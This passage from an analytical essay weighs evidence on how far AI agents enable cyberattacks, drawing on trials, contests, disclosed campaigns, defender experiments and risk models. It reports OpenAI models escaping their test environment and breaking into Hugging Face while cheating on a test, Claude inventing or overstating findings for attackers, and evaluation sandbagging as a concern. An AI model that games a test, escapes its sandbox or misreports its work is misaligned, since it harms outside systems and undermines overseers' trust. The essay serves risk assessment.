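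Despite the title, no novices took part in the follow-up. RAND's researchers, who already knew the challenges, ran the agents. A novice would still have to install Claude Code and notice when it had stalled, though these are much smaller obstacles than learning to hack. In at least one of the successes, the model used progress that a different model had left on the target. The targets had no active defenders, which Sperisen and colleagues consider the main gap in this kind of test.

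The follow-up used newer models and had them act on their own instead of advising a person. Because both changes came at once, we can't tell from RAND's results alone how much each one contributed.

### What changes when the model can act

A live hacking contest on a university campus comes closer to separating the two, because people and agents used the same models. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, gave 41 of the 95 contestants a chat assistant that ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 or Haiku 3.5. They also had autonomous agents attempt the same 17 new challenges with those three models, in four different harnesses. The contest had 7,700 points available:

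| Agent | Points | Place if entered against the human teams |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial security agent, Sonnet 4.5 | 4,900 | Second |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 4,600 | Third |
| Commercial security agent, Opus 4.1 | 4,300 | Fifth |
| Commercial security agent, Haiku 3.5 | 1,100 | Outside the leading teams |

The best agent ran for about four hours and cost less than $100, while the contest lasted 24 hours. Tang and colleagues conclude that the contestants' prompts, and the information missing from them, limited results more often than the model's reasoning did.

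Contestants most often pasted in the whole challenge with a request such as "solve this", and the agents started with much the same description, so vague instructions alone can't explain the difference. An agent could look up missing information by running a command and reading the result. Contestants using the chat assistant had to do the work of a harness, running commands for the model and sending back the output. They rejected fewer than 1% of the assistant's suggestions, but they were slow, typically taking 23 seconds to return a suggested command's output, and they often left out details the model needed.

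The contest supports part of the goal-and-action hypothesis, since the same models achieved more when they could act directly. It provides little evidence about intent understanding, because capture-the-flag tasks have explicit goals. Contestants rated the assistant as good at understanding their requests but poor at giving complete, usable solutions.

The comparison is imperfect because the agents had up to three attempts at each challenge, while contestants could divide their time as they liked or ignore the assistant. The agent using Haiku 3.5 scored low, which shows that the ability to act did little for a weak model. Both changes in RAND's follow-up probably mattered, because newer models reason better and recover from more errors, and an agent no longer depends on a novice to describe each error accurately.

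Agents can also compete with professionals on a real network. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) compared ten professionals with several agents on a university network of about 8,000 machines. An agent called ARTEMIS came second overall. It found nine valid vulnerabilities, and 82% of its reports were correct. Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. But agents in existing harnesses, including Codex, did worse than most of the professionals, so a good result depended on the software around the model. The agents raised more false alarms than the professionals and struggled with graphical interfaces.

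### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirms only a handful of successful break-ins, although some news coverage reported that 30 organisations were breached.

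Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. The operators chose the targets and approved three steps: the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen passwords to go further into a network, and the choice of what data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the result.

A simple calculation shows why this matters even though people stayed involved. If people still have to do a share $h$ of the work, and the AI's share takes none of their time, each person can handle up to

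$$\frac{1}{h}$$

times as much work as before. With $h$ between 10% and 20%, one operator could do the work of five to ten. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, estimated that the campaign would otherwise have taken about ten people. The formula also shows that making the AI faster can't raise this limit. An attacker who wants to do more has to reduce the share that people do.

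These percentages measure how much of the work people did, not how much it mattered. Choosing the targets took people little time, but it spared the model the kind of open-ended search that agents handled poorly in the Wiz and Irregular experiment. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Klein said that building the harness was the hardest part of the operation and took a lot of human labour. The group used mostly ordinary, freely available security tools and put its effort into connecting them to the model. In this campaign, skilled people made a capable model useful largely by building software around it.

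Claude also created work for the operators by often overstating its findings and sometimes inventing them. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* concludes that checking these claims slowed the campaign. A similar mistake by Sonnet 4.5 ended the attempt in the Canadian simulation, but in the campaign a person could catch such mistakes.

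Outsiders can't check most of this account. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that Anthropic had published no technical traces that defenders could look for, and that existing tools could already do what it described. Jen Easterly, a former head of America's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for the disclosure but pointed out that outsiders didn't know how often people had intervened or which tasks AI had sped up. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared technical details privately. The estimate of 80% to 90% therefore rests on one company's reading of its own records and can't include work the group did without Claude.

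### Attackers with less skill

A campaign in early 2026 looks more like RAND's original trial. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group with low to medium skill who broke into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries in less than six weeks. The attacker got in through weak passwords and exposed login pages, without exploiting any flaws in the devices, and used AI to write the plans and much of the software.

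AI let this attacker operate on a scale that would once have required a larger and more skilled team. The AI's instructions were technically accurate, but the attacker couldn't adapt when a target differed from the plan, and mostly failed at anything beyond the simplest routes. When defences were good, the attacker moved on to an easier victim. Being unable to adapt matters less to an attacker who can choose among thousands of targets than to one who needs to get into a particular one.

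Later attackers handed more of the work to AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that the approach from the 2025 espionage campaign has spread to every kind of attacker the company investigated. Anyone can now download harnesses with much of the functionality that the espionage group had to build for itself. In most of the cases, AI directed or carried out the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. One activist working alone took about 140,000 records from a platform for managing political campaigns. None of the attacks used Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos.

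Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Its cases support a weaker claim, because some of the attackers were not beginners. One group included two university computing students, one of whom had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. Anthropic also says it chose the most notable cases, not typical ones.

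A larger sample offers only weak evidence that an attacker's skill matters little. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the attacker, the AI's contribution and the potential harm. The attacker's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation. The score measures how worrying an account looked, not whether its attacks succeeded. The sample also leaves out attackers who avoided detection, and they may be the most skilled.

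Most of the 832 accounts used AI for preparation, such as writing malicious software. Only 54 used it to move from one machine to another inside a network, and those accounts had unusually high risk scores. Over the year, the share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%, partly because more people used AI during live attacks. Better detection may also have contributed.

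In November 2026, Google described an attack in which the AI tools succeeded on their own (Otto, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, 2026). The tools were fast but left obvious traces, which fits Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra was no better than its predecessor at evading detection. The same month, Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents (The Hacker News, *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*, 2026). Four succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure. The International AI Safety Report 2026 had judged that AI couldn't reliably carry out long attacks without people (TechInformed, *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*), but these cases make that judgment out of date.

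Four out of five is not a success rate, though, because an attack that fails quietly may never be noticed or confirmed. Known attacks are a poor sample in other ways too. AWS could study its attacker in such detail only because the attacker had left plans and victims' data on an open server. Anthropic can see attacks that use Claude but not those that use an open-weight model on the attacker's own computers. The record probably leaves out careful attackers and many incompetent ones whose attempts failed. The cases prove that certain attacks are possible, but not how common these attacks are or how often they work.

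### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model. They got out of their test environment and used at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems.

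This is strong evidence that skill seen in tests can carry over to real systems, because nobody had planted these flaws or prepared a route. Epoch AI argues that the models' results on ExploitGym, FrontierCyber and AISI's ranges had already shown that they could do this, although nobody could have predicted the details. Epoch AI made that judgement after the event, when it is easier to pick out the tests that turned out to be predictive. But the tests it cites do cover the main abilities involved, which are finding new flaws and combining several of them into one attack.

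The models also had advantages that most attackers lack. OpenAI had removed safeguards for the test, and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that the models used substantial computing power on the attack. The incident also shows that a model can be skilled at attacking without understanding what its operator wants. OpenAI wanted an honest test result, but the models pursued the wrong goal and still managed to break in.

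Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher, doubts that the intrusion needed such advanced models. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), he says that an open-weight model from 2025, in a harness built for penetration testing, could escape similarly and break into "most networks". He thinks the incident surprises only people who assumed that OpenAI's test environments were more secure.

Older models' success with Incalmo makes the part about networks plausible, but Incalmo supplied ready-made attacks on published flaws, whereas OpenAI's models had to find new flaws. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, before the gap narrowed to 4 to 7 months. An open-weight model from late 2025 would therefore have roughly matched a closed model from the first half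 of that year, and no model finished The Last Ones until April 2026.

That comparison doesn't refute Ptacek, because AISI didn't use a harness as specialised as the one he has in mind. He may well be right about networks with known weaknesses, but his claim is a guess that nobody has tested publicly for intrusions that depend on several unknown flaws. If he is right, restricting access to the newest models would prevent fewer attacks than it seems, since anyone can download the older ones and build software around them.

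### How much skilled direction still adds

Companies that tried Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in spring 2026 mostly found that the models worked best alongside experienced researchers. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* collects several of their accounts. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, used the models to find 75 flaws in its own products, compared with its usual 5 to 10 a month, but about 30% of the models' reports were false alarms. Cisco warned that the models' convincing-sounding claims were wrong too often to rely on without review. It got better results by having the system verify its own findings than by telling the model to be careful.

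When AISI used AI to look for weaknesses in its own cloud systems, it similarly found that methods requiring more human effort gave more conclusive results. In one method people worked alongside the model, and in another they built an automated test beforehand. Human skill can therefore improve an attack even if nobody is watching while it runs.

Lee Klarich of Palo Alto Networks doubts that the need for expertise will hold attackers back, because they already know how attacks work. This is a good argument about professional criminals and spies, but it doesn't apply to novices, for whom the evidence is mixed. RAND's trial gave weak evidence that AI helps novices most. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports nearly the opposite. In a contest with 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents, experienced teams gained a lot from the agents,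 while less skilled teams did worse with them. If teams chose whether to use agents, those that did may have differed from the rest in other ways.

The kind of skill matters too. In the campus contest, 64% of people who knew a lot about AI but little about hacking earned intermediate or high scores, while 85% of those who knew little about either solved at most one challenge. Experienced AI users succeeded at 62% of the tasks they brought to the assistant, compared with 27% for inexperienced ones. Much of their advantage came from giving the model useful context. Agents can increasingly collect that context themselves, so skill with AI will probably lose value sooner than knowledge of hacking. Hacking experts told the assistant which explanations were worth pursuing, while novices, like the autonomous agents, often got stuck on bad ones.

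Professional testers' experience probably overstates how much human supervision an attacker needs, because some of their work protects the client and adds nothing to the attack. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 85% of the testers surveyed thought people would still be necessary even if AI could do the whole job. In the accompanying experiment, testers with AI made more valid findings and got further into the target, but they also strayed outside the permitted scope more often. Legitimate testers have to prevent this, which takes human work that a criminal can skip.

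## How should the answer change estimates of risk?

The damage that AI-assisted attacks do in a year depends on more than the skill of the agents. It also depends on how many people attack, how often they try, and how much harm each success causes. A simple estimate of the expected harm multiplies four terms:

$$R = N \times A \times p \times H$$

Here $N$ is the number of attackers, $A$ is the number of attempts each makes in a year, $p$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $H$ is the average harm from a success.

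To illustrate the estimate with invented numbers, suppose 100 attackers each make 20 attempts a year, each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and each success does $1 million of damage. If the attackers choose a different organisation for every attempt, they break into about 100 organisations and do $100 million of damage. If each attacker instead keeps trying the same organisation until they get in, their chance of succeeding within 20 independent attempts is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%, so the expected damage is about $64 million.

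Detection lowers this further. Suppose each failed attempt has a chance $d$ of alerting the defenders and ending the campaign. The chance that the attacker gets in within $k$ attempts is then

$$p\,\frac{1-q^k}{1-q}, \qquad q=(1-p)(1-d)$$

where $q$ is the chance that an attempt fails without anyone noticing. If $d$ is 10%, the 64% falls to 33%:

| Invented campaign against one organisation | No detection | 10% chance that a failure ends the campaign |
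|---|---|---|
| 5% chance per attempt, 20 attempts | 64% | 33% |
| 5% chance per attempt, 40 attempts | 87% | 34% |
| 10% chance per attempt, 20 attempts | 88% | 52% |

Doubling the number of attempts helps the attacker about as much as doubling the chance of success when there is no detection, but extra attempts add almost nothing when there is, because the campaign has nearly always ended before the attacker can make them. Tests without defenders therefore overstate the benefit of a larger budget. Skill at evasion is also worth measuring separately, since halving the chance of detection in this example would raise the 33% to 45%.

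### What active defenders change

Few tests include defenders who respond to an attack. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 attack four simulated networks, first unopposed and then against AI defenders. On the networks of 6 and 30 machines, they compared placing a defender on one machine with defending every machine. On the other two, they compared a small model and Opus 4.6 as defenders.

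| Network | No defender | Weaker defence | Stronger defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 targets taken | 4 | 0 |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 targets taken | 18 to 21 | 0 |
| Company network | 11 machines taken | 11 | 6 |
| Military network | 16 machines taken | 0 | 0 |

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues summarise this as a fall in the attacker's success rate from 41–100% on undefended networks to 0–55% on defended ones. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) misquotes the result as a reduction *by* 0–55%, which would be a much weaker effect. The original summary covers only the better defences. A lone defender made almost no difference on the 30-machine network, and the small model made none on the company network.

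The conditions also favoured the defenders, who had the network plans and the administrator passwords. On the 30-machine network they won by making every server unreachable, which a real company couldn't do without locking out its own staff and customers. On the military network, the fall from 16 machines to none exaggerates what the defenders achieved, because the unopposed attacker had needed about 48 hours over several sessions and the defended runs ended in under seven hours. In its first unopposed session of about four hours, the attacker took only three machines. Most of the comparisons seem to rest on a single run, and the small model is a product of Alias Robotics, where most of the researchers work.

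The follow-up suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the network's design. Balassone and colleagues ran 20 more experiments with AI defenders, ten each on the company and military networks. The attacker compromised the company network every time, whichever model was defending it. Every experiment on the military network ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. The follow-up included no undefended runs, so it doesn't show how much the defenders contributed.

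A defender can lower the risk even when it fails to stop the attacker. When Opus 4.6 defended the company network, the attack took about 12 hours instead of 4, so an attacker with limited time could make only about a third as many attempts. Each successful attack also reached about half as many machines. If harm were proportional to the number of machines taken, the expected harm would fall by about four-fifths. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because the attacker still gained control of the system that manages the network's accounts.

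### Which term each limit affects

The things that could hold an agent back affect different parts of the estimate:

| Limit | What changes most when it is removed |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Chance of success against difficult targets, and harm per success if those targets are more valuable |
| Execution | Chance of success, especially in long attacks |
| Intent understanding | Number of attackers, because fewer need to know how to direct an agent, and attempts per attacker, because each attempt takes less supervision |
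| Harness | Chance of success, and number of attackers once someone shares the harness |
| Budget | Attempts per attacker |
| Operator's skill | Number of attackers |

A small improvement that everyone can use may do more damage than a large one that few can. In the earlier example, 100 attackers choose a new organisation for every attempt. If a new model raises the chance of success from 5% to 20%, but only five of them can get access to it, they achieve 15 more break-ins a year. A free harness for older models that raises the chance to only 8%, but for all 100 attackers, leads to 60 more.

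The comparison reverses if the new model lets attackers break into more valuable targets. If the five attackers use it where a success does $10 million of damage instead of $1 million, they add about $195 million of damage a year, compared with $60 million from the harness. Counting only break-ins would leave out this difference in damage.

The two hypotheses suggest different precautions. If attackers mainly lack a model that reasons well enough, restricting access to the best models delays them. If they mainly lack a good harness or a skilled operator, restricting the newest model achieves less, because they can do more with the models they already have. Older and open-weight models then matter more, and a test score for the model alone understates the risk. Anyone tracking the risk would have to watch for new harnesses and falling prices as well as new models.

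### How much time does restricting a model buy?

Restricting one company's model doesn't keep a capability scarce for long if a competitor is only weeks behind. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, and defenders expected this to give them a head start. Less than a month later, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview.

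GPT-5.5 was also a closed model, so OpenAI could monitor its users and block some requests. The developer of an open-weight model can't do either, can't withdraw the model after release, and can't stop users from removing its safeguards. The delay before open-weight models catch up is therefore a better guide to how long restrictions keep a capability from determined attackers.

AISI estimated this delay at 4 to 7 months in July 2026. Both figures come mainly from GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released that June. On short tasks it matched closed models from February, but in the cyber ranges it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on short tasks, but it got less far through The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for cyber work. Open-weight models may therefore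 lag further behind in long attacks, although AISI considers its evidence from the ranges weaker because it has few of them. In October, Epoch AI estimated the lag at 6 to 7 months.

In December, the AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced that an open-weight model had matched a leading closed model from June on three new ranges. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, and its developer, Moonshot, published the weights in November. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, and Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, give the results:

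| Complete attacks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life: small company network, starting inside | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced: better protected, starting outside | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Zero Energy: no planted route | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro was released about four and a half months after Mythos 5, so the lag has stayed within AISI's earlier range. But the level of skill that becomes freely available after that lag has risen. Kimi K3.1 Pro can sometimes take over a small network with antivirus software on every machine, and it refused none of the tasks. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach the level of today's best closed models in 2027. Those closed models include the ones that solved Zero Energy.

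One of the two models could still be considerably better than the other, because with 3 successes in 10 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. Their average progress on Doing Life was similar, however, at 20 of 23 steps for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 19 for Mythos 5. The tests also didn't cover exploit development, where open-weight models may be further behind. NIST, the American standards agency, reports that the earlier Kimi K3 didn't exploit any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws far enough to run its own code, whereas the most capable models did so for an average of 20.

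Open-weight models can also be cheap, which lets attackers afford more attempts. In July, AISI put the price of a 100-million-token attempt at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, but this helps only against targets that DeepSeek can sometimes beat. Kimi K3.1 Pro's successful attempts cost about $42 each. If its failed attempts cost about the same, the total cost per success was roughly $140 on Doing Life and $420 on the advanced version.

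A better harness could shorten the delay. AISI says its July tests probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. If the goal-and-action hypothesis is right, the underestimate could be large. AISI estimates that time horizons double every 4.7 months, so a harness that doubled the length of task an open-weight model could handle would equal 4.7 months of progress and reduce a seven-month delay to a little over two. Users of closed models could adopt the same harness, so the best systems might stay as far ahead, but defenders would still have less time before a given capability became available to everyone.

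### What a capability score leaves out

Even an accurate capability score covers only part of the risk. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, point out that risk assessment normally involves identifying a hazard and estimating how often it will occur and what the consequences will be. A benchmark identifies a hazard and gives some evidence of frequency, since attackers are more likely to use a tool that works. But attackers also care whether the tool cuts their costs, reaches more victims, requires little expertise and gets past defences. The consequences depend on who adopts the tool, and on whether it makes new kinds of attack possible or brings in new attackers.

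Language models can write persuasive phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or money, and ChatGPT made such models widely available in late 2022. Yet the FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023. An industry group that tracks phishing saw a sudden drop that year, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away web domains. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that the difficulty of writing emails probably wasn't limiting scammers, although they acknowledge that slow adoption could also explain the figures. They also cite an argument that some scammers deliberately make their emails look suspicious so that only the most gullible people reply. If so, tests of persuasive writing don't measure the skill those scammers need.

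Lukošiūtė and Swanda applied their framework to attackers who ask an ordinary chat assistant questions. Models usually complied with the 100 test prompts, but their answers were only moderately accurate, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk moderate. That judgement is out of date because attackers have since moved on to agents. Their broader argument still holds, and it explains why records of real attacks matter despite being a poor sample. Those records are evidence of what attackers have chosen to adopt, which a benchmark can't measure.

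Rodriguez and colleagues try to connect test scores with attackers' decisions by measuring costs. They compare their method to the way economists measure inflation, by tracking the price of a basket of goods. It has four steps:

1. Assemble a basket of typical attacks, chosen because they are common, cause serious harm and could benefit from AI.
2. Find the bottlenecks in each attack.
3. Build realistic tests of whether AI makes those stages cheaper.
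4. Combine the savings into an overall score, perhaps with more weight on the commonest or most important attacks.

As an invented example, suppose an attack takes 100 hours of skilled work, including 60 hours to build an exploit and 10 hours for reconnaissance. An AI that makes reconnaissance ten times as fast saves 9 hours, while one that does the same for exploit building saves 54. Under this method, defenders would focus on exploit building, even if an AI scored equally well on tests of both skills.

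The overall score could mislead because it averages across the stages of an attack. If AI removes almost all the effort from five stages but can't complete the sixth, the average saving looks large, but novices who can't do the sixth stage themselves still fail, so only experts who can do it benefit. The savings in effort also depend on the harness. In Rodriguez and colleagues' tests of Gemini 2.0 Flash, the agent could run only 30 commands per challenge, far fewer than in most current tests.

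### A published estimate of the whole risk

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public attempt to put numbers on AI-enabled cyber risk. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, led the project, which modelled nine kinds of attack using the same four terms as the simple estimate above. For each kind, the team used past cases and threat intelligence to estimate the yearly damage without AI, and broke the attack into steps based on MITRE's catalogue. They then estimated how an AI with a given score on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, would change each term.

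Nine security experts made these estimates for one of the scenarios, in two rounds with a discussion in between. Language models playing the part of experts provided estimates on a larger scale. To combine the estimates, a computer draws a random value for each term from the range that an expert considers plausible, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times to produce a range of possible damage.

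In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available at the time increased the estimated risk. None of the four terms accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios, and neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently benefited more from AI. This is some evidence against treating any one limit as decisive, although it comes from expert judgement rather than observed attacks.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The experts disagreed far more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success, which tests of AI measure most directly. Errors also compound because the risk estimate multiplies these four terms. If each term could be three times too high or too low, and the errors were independent, the estimate could be about nine times too high or too low. The language models generally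 predicted less risk than the human experts and were more confident, so the scenarios that relied on them may be too optimistic.

Another problem is that the Cybench benchmark is close to saturated, so it can no longer show how much more dangerous a newer model is.

### Arguing that a model can't do harm

A developer can avoid estimating the number of attackers or the damage if it can show that its model is too weak to add much to the danger. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how such an argument would work. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation already use them.

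The template starts by claiming that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The developer identifies the easiest ways in which the model could do serious harm, because a model that can't help with these is unlikely to help with harder attacks. Each combines a type of attacker, a type of attack and a target. One example is a technically minded person without security training who uses the model to attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The developer then chooses tests that require similar skills, such as capture-the-flag challenges, and works out what score would indicate apprentice-level help, ideally by testing people. It then tests the model and shows that the score stays below that level.

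Goemans and colleagues also list ways in which the argument could fail. A developer that wants to release its model has an incentive to choose tasks the model does badly on. AI may also enable new kinds of attack that nobody thought to test for. For these, the template relies on monitoring and on the developer being able to take the model offline quickly, which it can't do once it has published the weights.

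The elicitation gap weakens the argument's central step, from "the model failed the test" to "the model can't do this". That step is valid only if the evaluators got as much out of the model as an attacker could. Goemans and colleagues therefore want evaluators to keep improving the prompts, tools, harness and task-specific training until further work brings little gain. They also want evidence that the model isn't deliberately underperforming. Finally, they recommend setting the danger threshold low enough to leave a margin, because a state might have private training data or methods that the evaluators lack.

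It is hard to know how large that margin should be. If a solve rate of 30% would be dangerous and a better harness might triple the model's score, the developer would want a measured score below 10%. But with Incalmo, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 37 networks instead of 3, about twelve times as many. Allowing for a gain that large would require a measured score below about 2.4%. Even a score of zero might not be safe, since Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed the Equifax simulation with standard tools but completed it with Incalmo. Reading the records of failed attempts doesn't establish the right margin either, because Koyalwar's two estimates of how many failures were due to poor elicitation differed fivefold.

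How long such an argument remains valid depends on which hypothesis is right. If reasoning is the main limit, a well-tested model should stay about as safe as it was on release, and the developer mainly has to repeat the work for the next one. If execution and the harness matter more, the argument can fail without any change to the model if someone publishes a better harness. The developer of a closed model can then retest it and restrict it if necessary, but the developer of an open-weight model would have to leave a safety margin for every harness improvement that attackers might use for as long as copies exist.

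### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

OpenAI sets capability thresholds that determine how much protection a model needs. A model reaches "Critical", the highest level for cyber capability, if it can either develop exploits for unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems or carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal.

The definition covers more than reasoning, because a model working from a high-level goal must also understand what the operator wants and finish a long attack. In the risk estimate, exploits for well-defended critical systems mainly raise the chance that an attack succeeds and the harm it does if it succeeds, while the ability to work from a goal alone mainly raises the number of attackers.

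OpenAI rates both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, but the public evidence for each part of the Critical definition is open to dispute. OpenAI and Irregular got different results against hardened targets. AISI says the Zero Energy runs support the rating, but those runs effectively began from a foothold and involved no human defenders.

A threshold like this helps decide when a developer needs stronger safeguards, but it doesn't measure risk. Murray and colleagues object that if a developer never estimates the harm, it can't know how much its safeguards reduce that harm or whether they are sufficient. Two models rated Critical could pose very different risks if one was available only to a few vetted companies and the other to anyone who paid for access.

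Once a model reaches this level, its developer can no longer argue that it is too weak to be dangerous. Goemans and colleagues mention two other arguments, that safeguards prevent the model from doing harm or that the model could do harm but reliably refrains. Both require evidence that a capability test doesn't provide, such as how often determined users get past the safeguards. Neither argument would work well for an open-weight model of the same ability, because anyone could remove its safeguards or retrain it.
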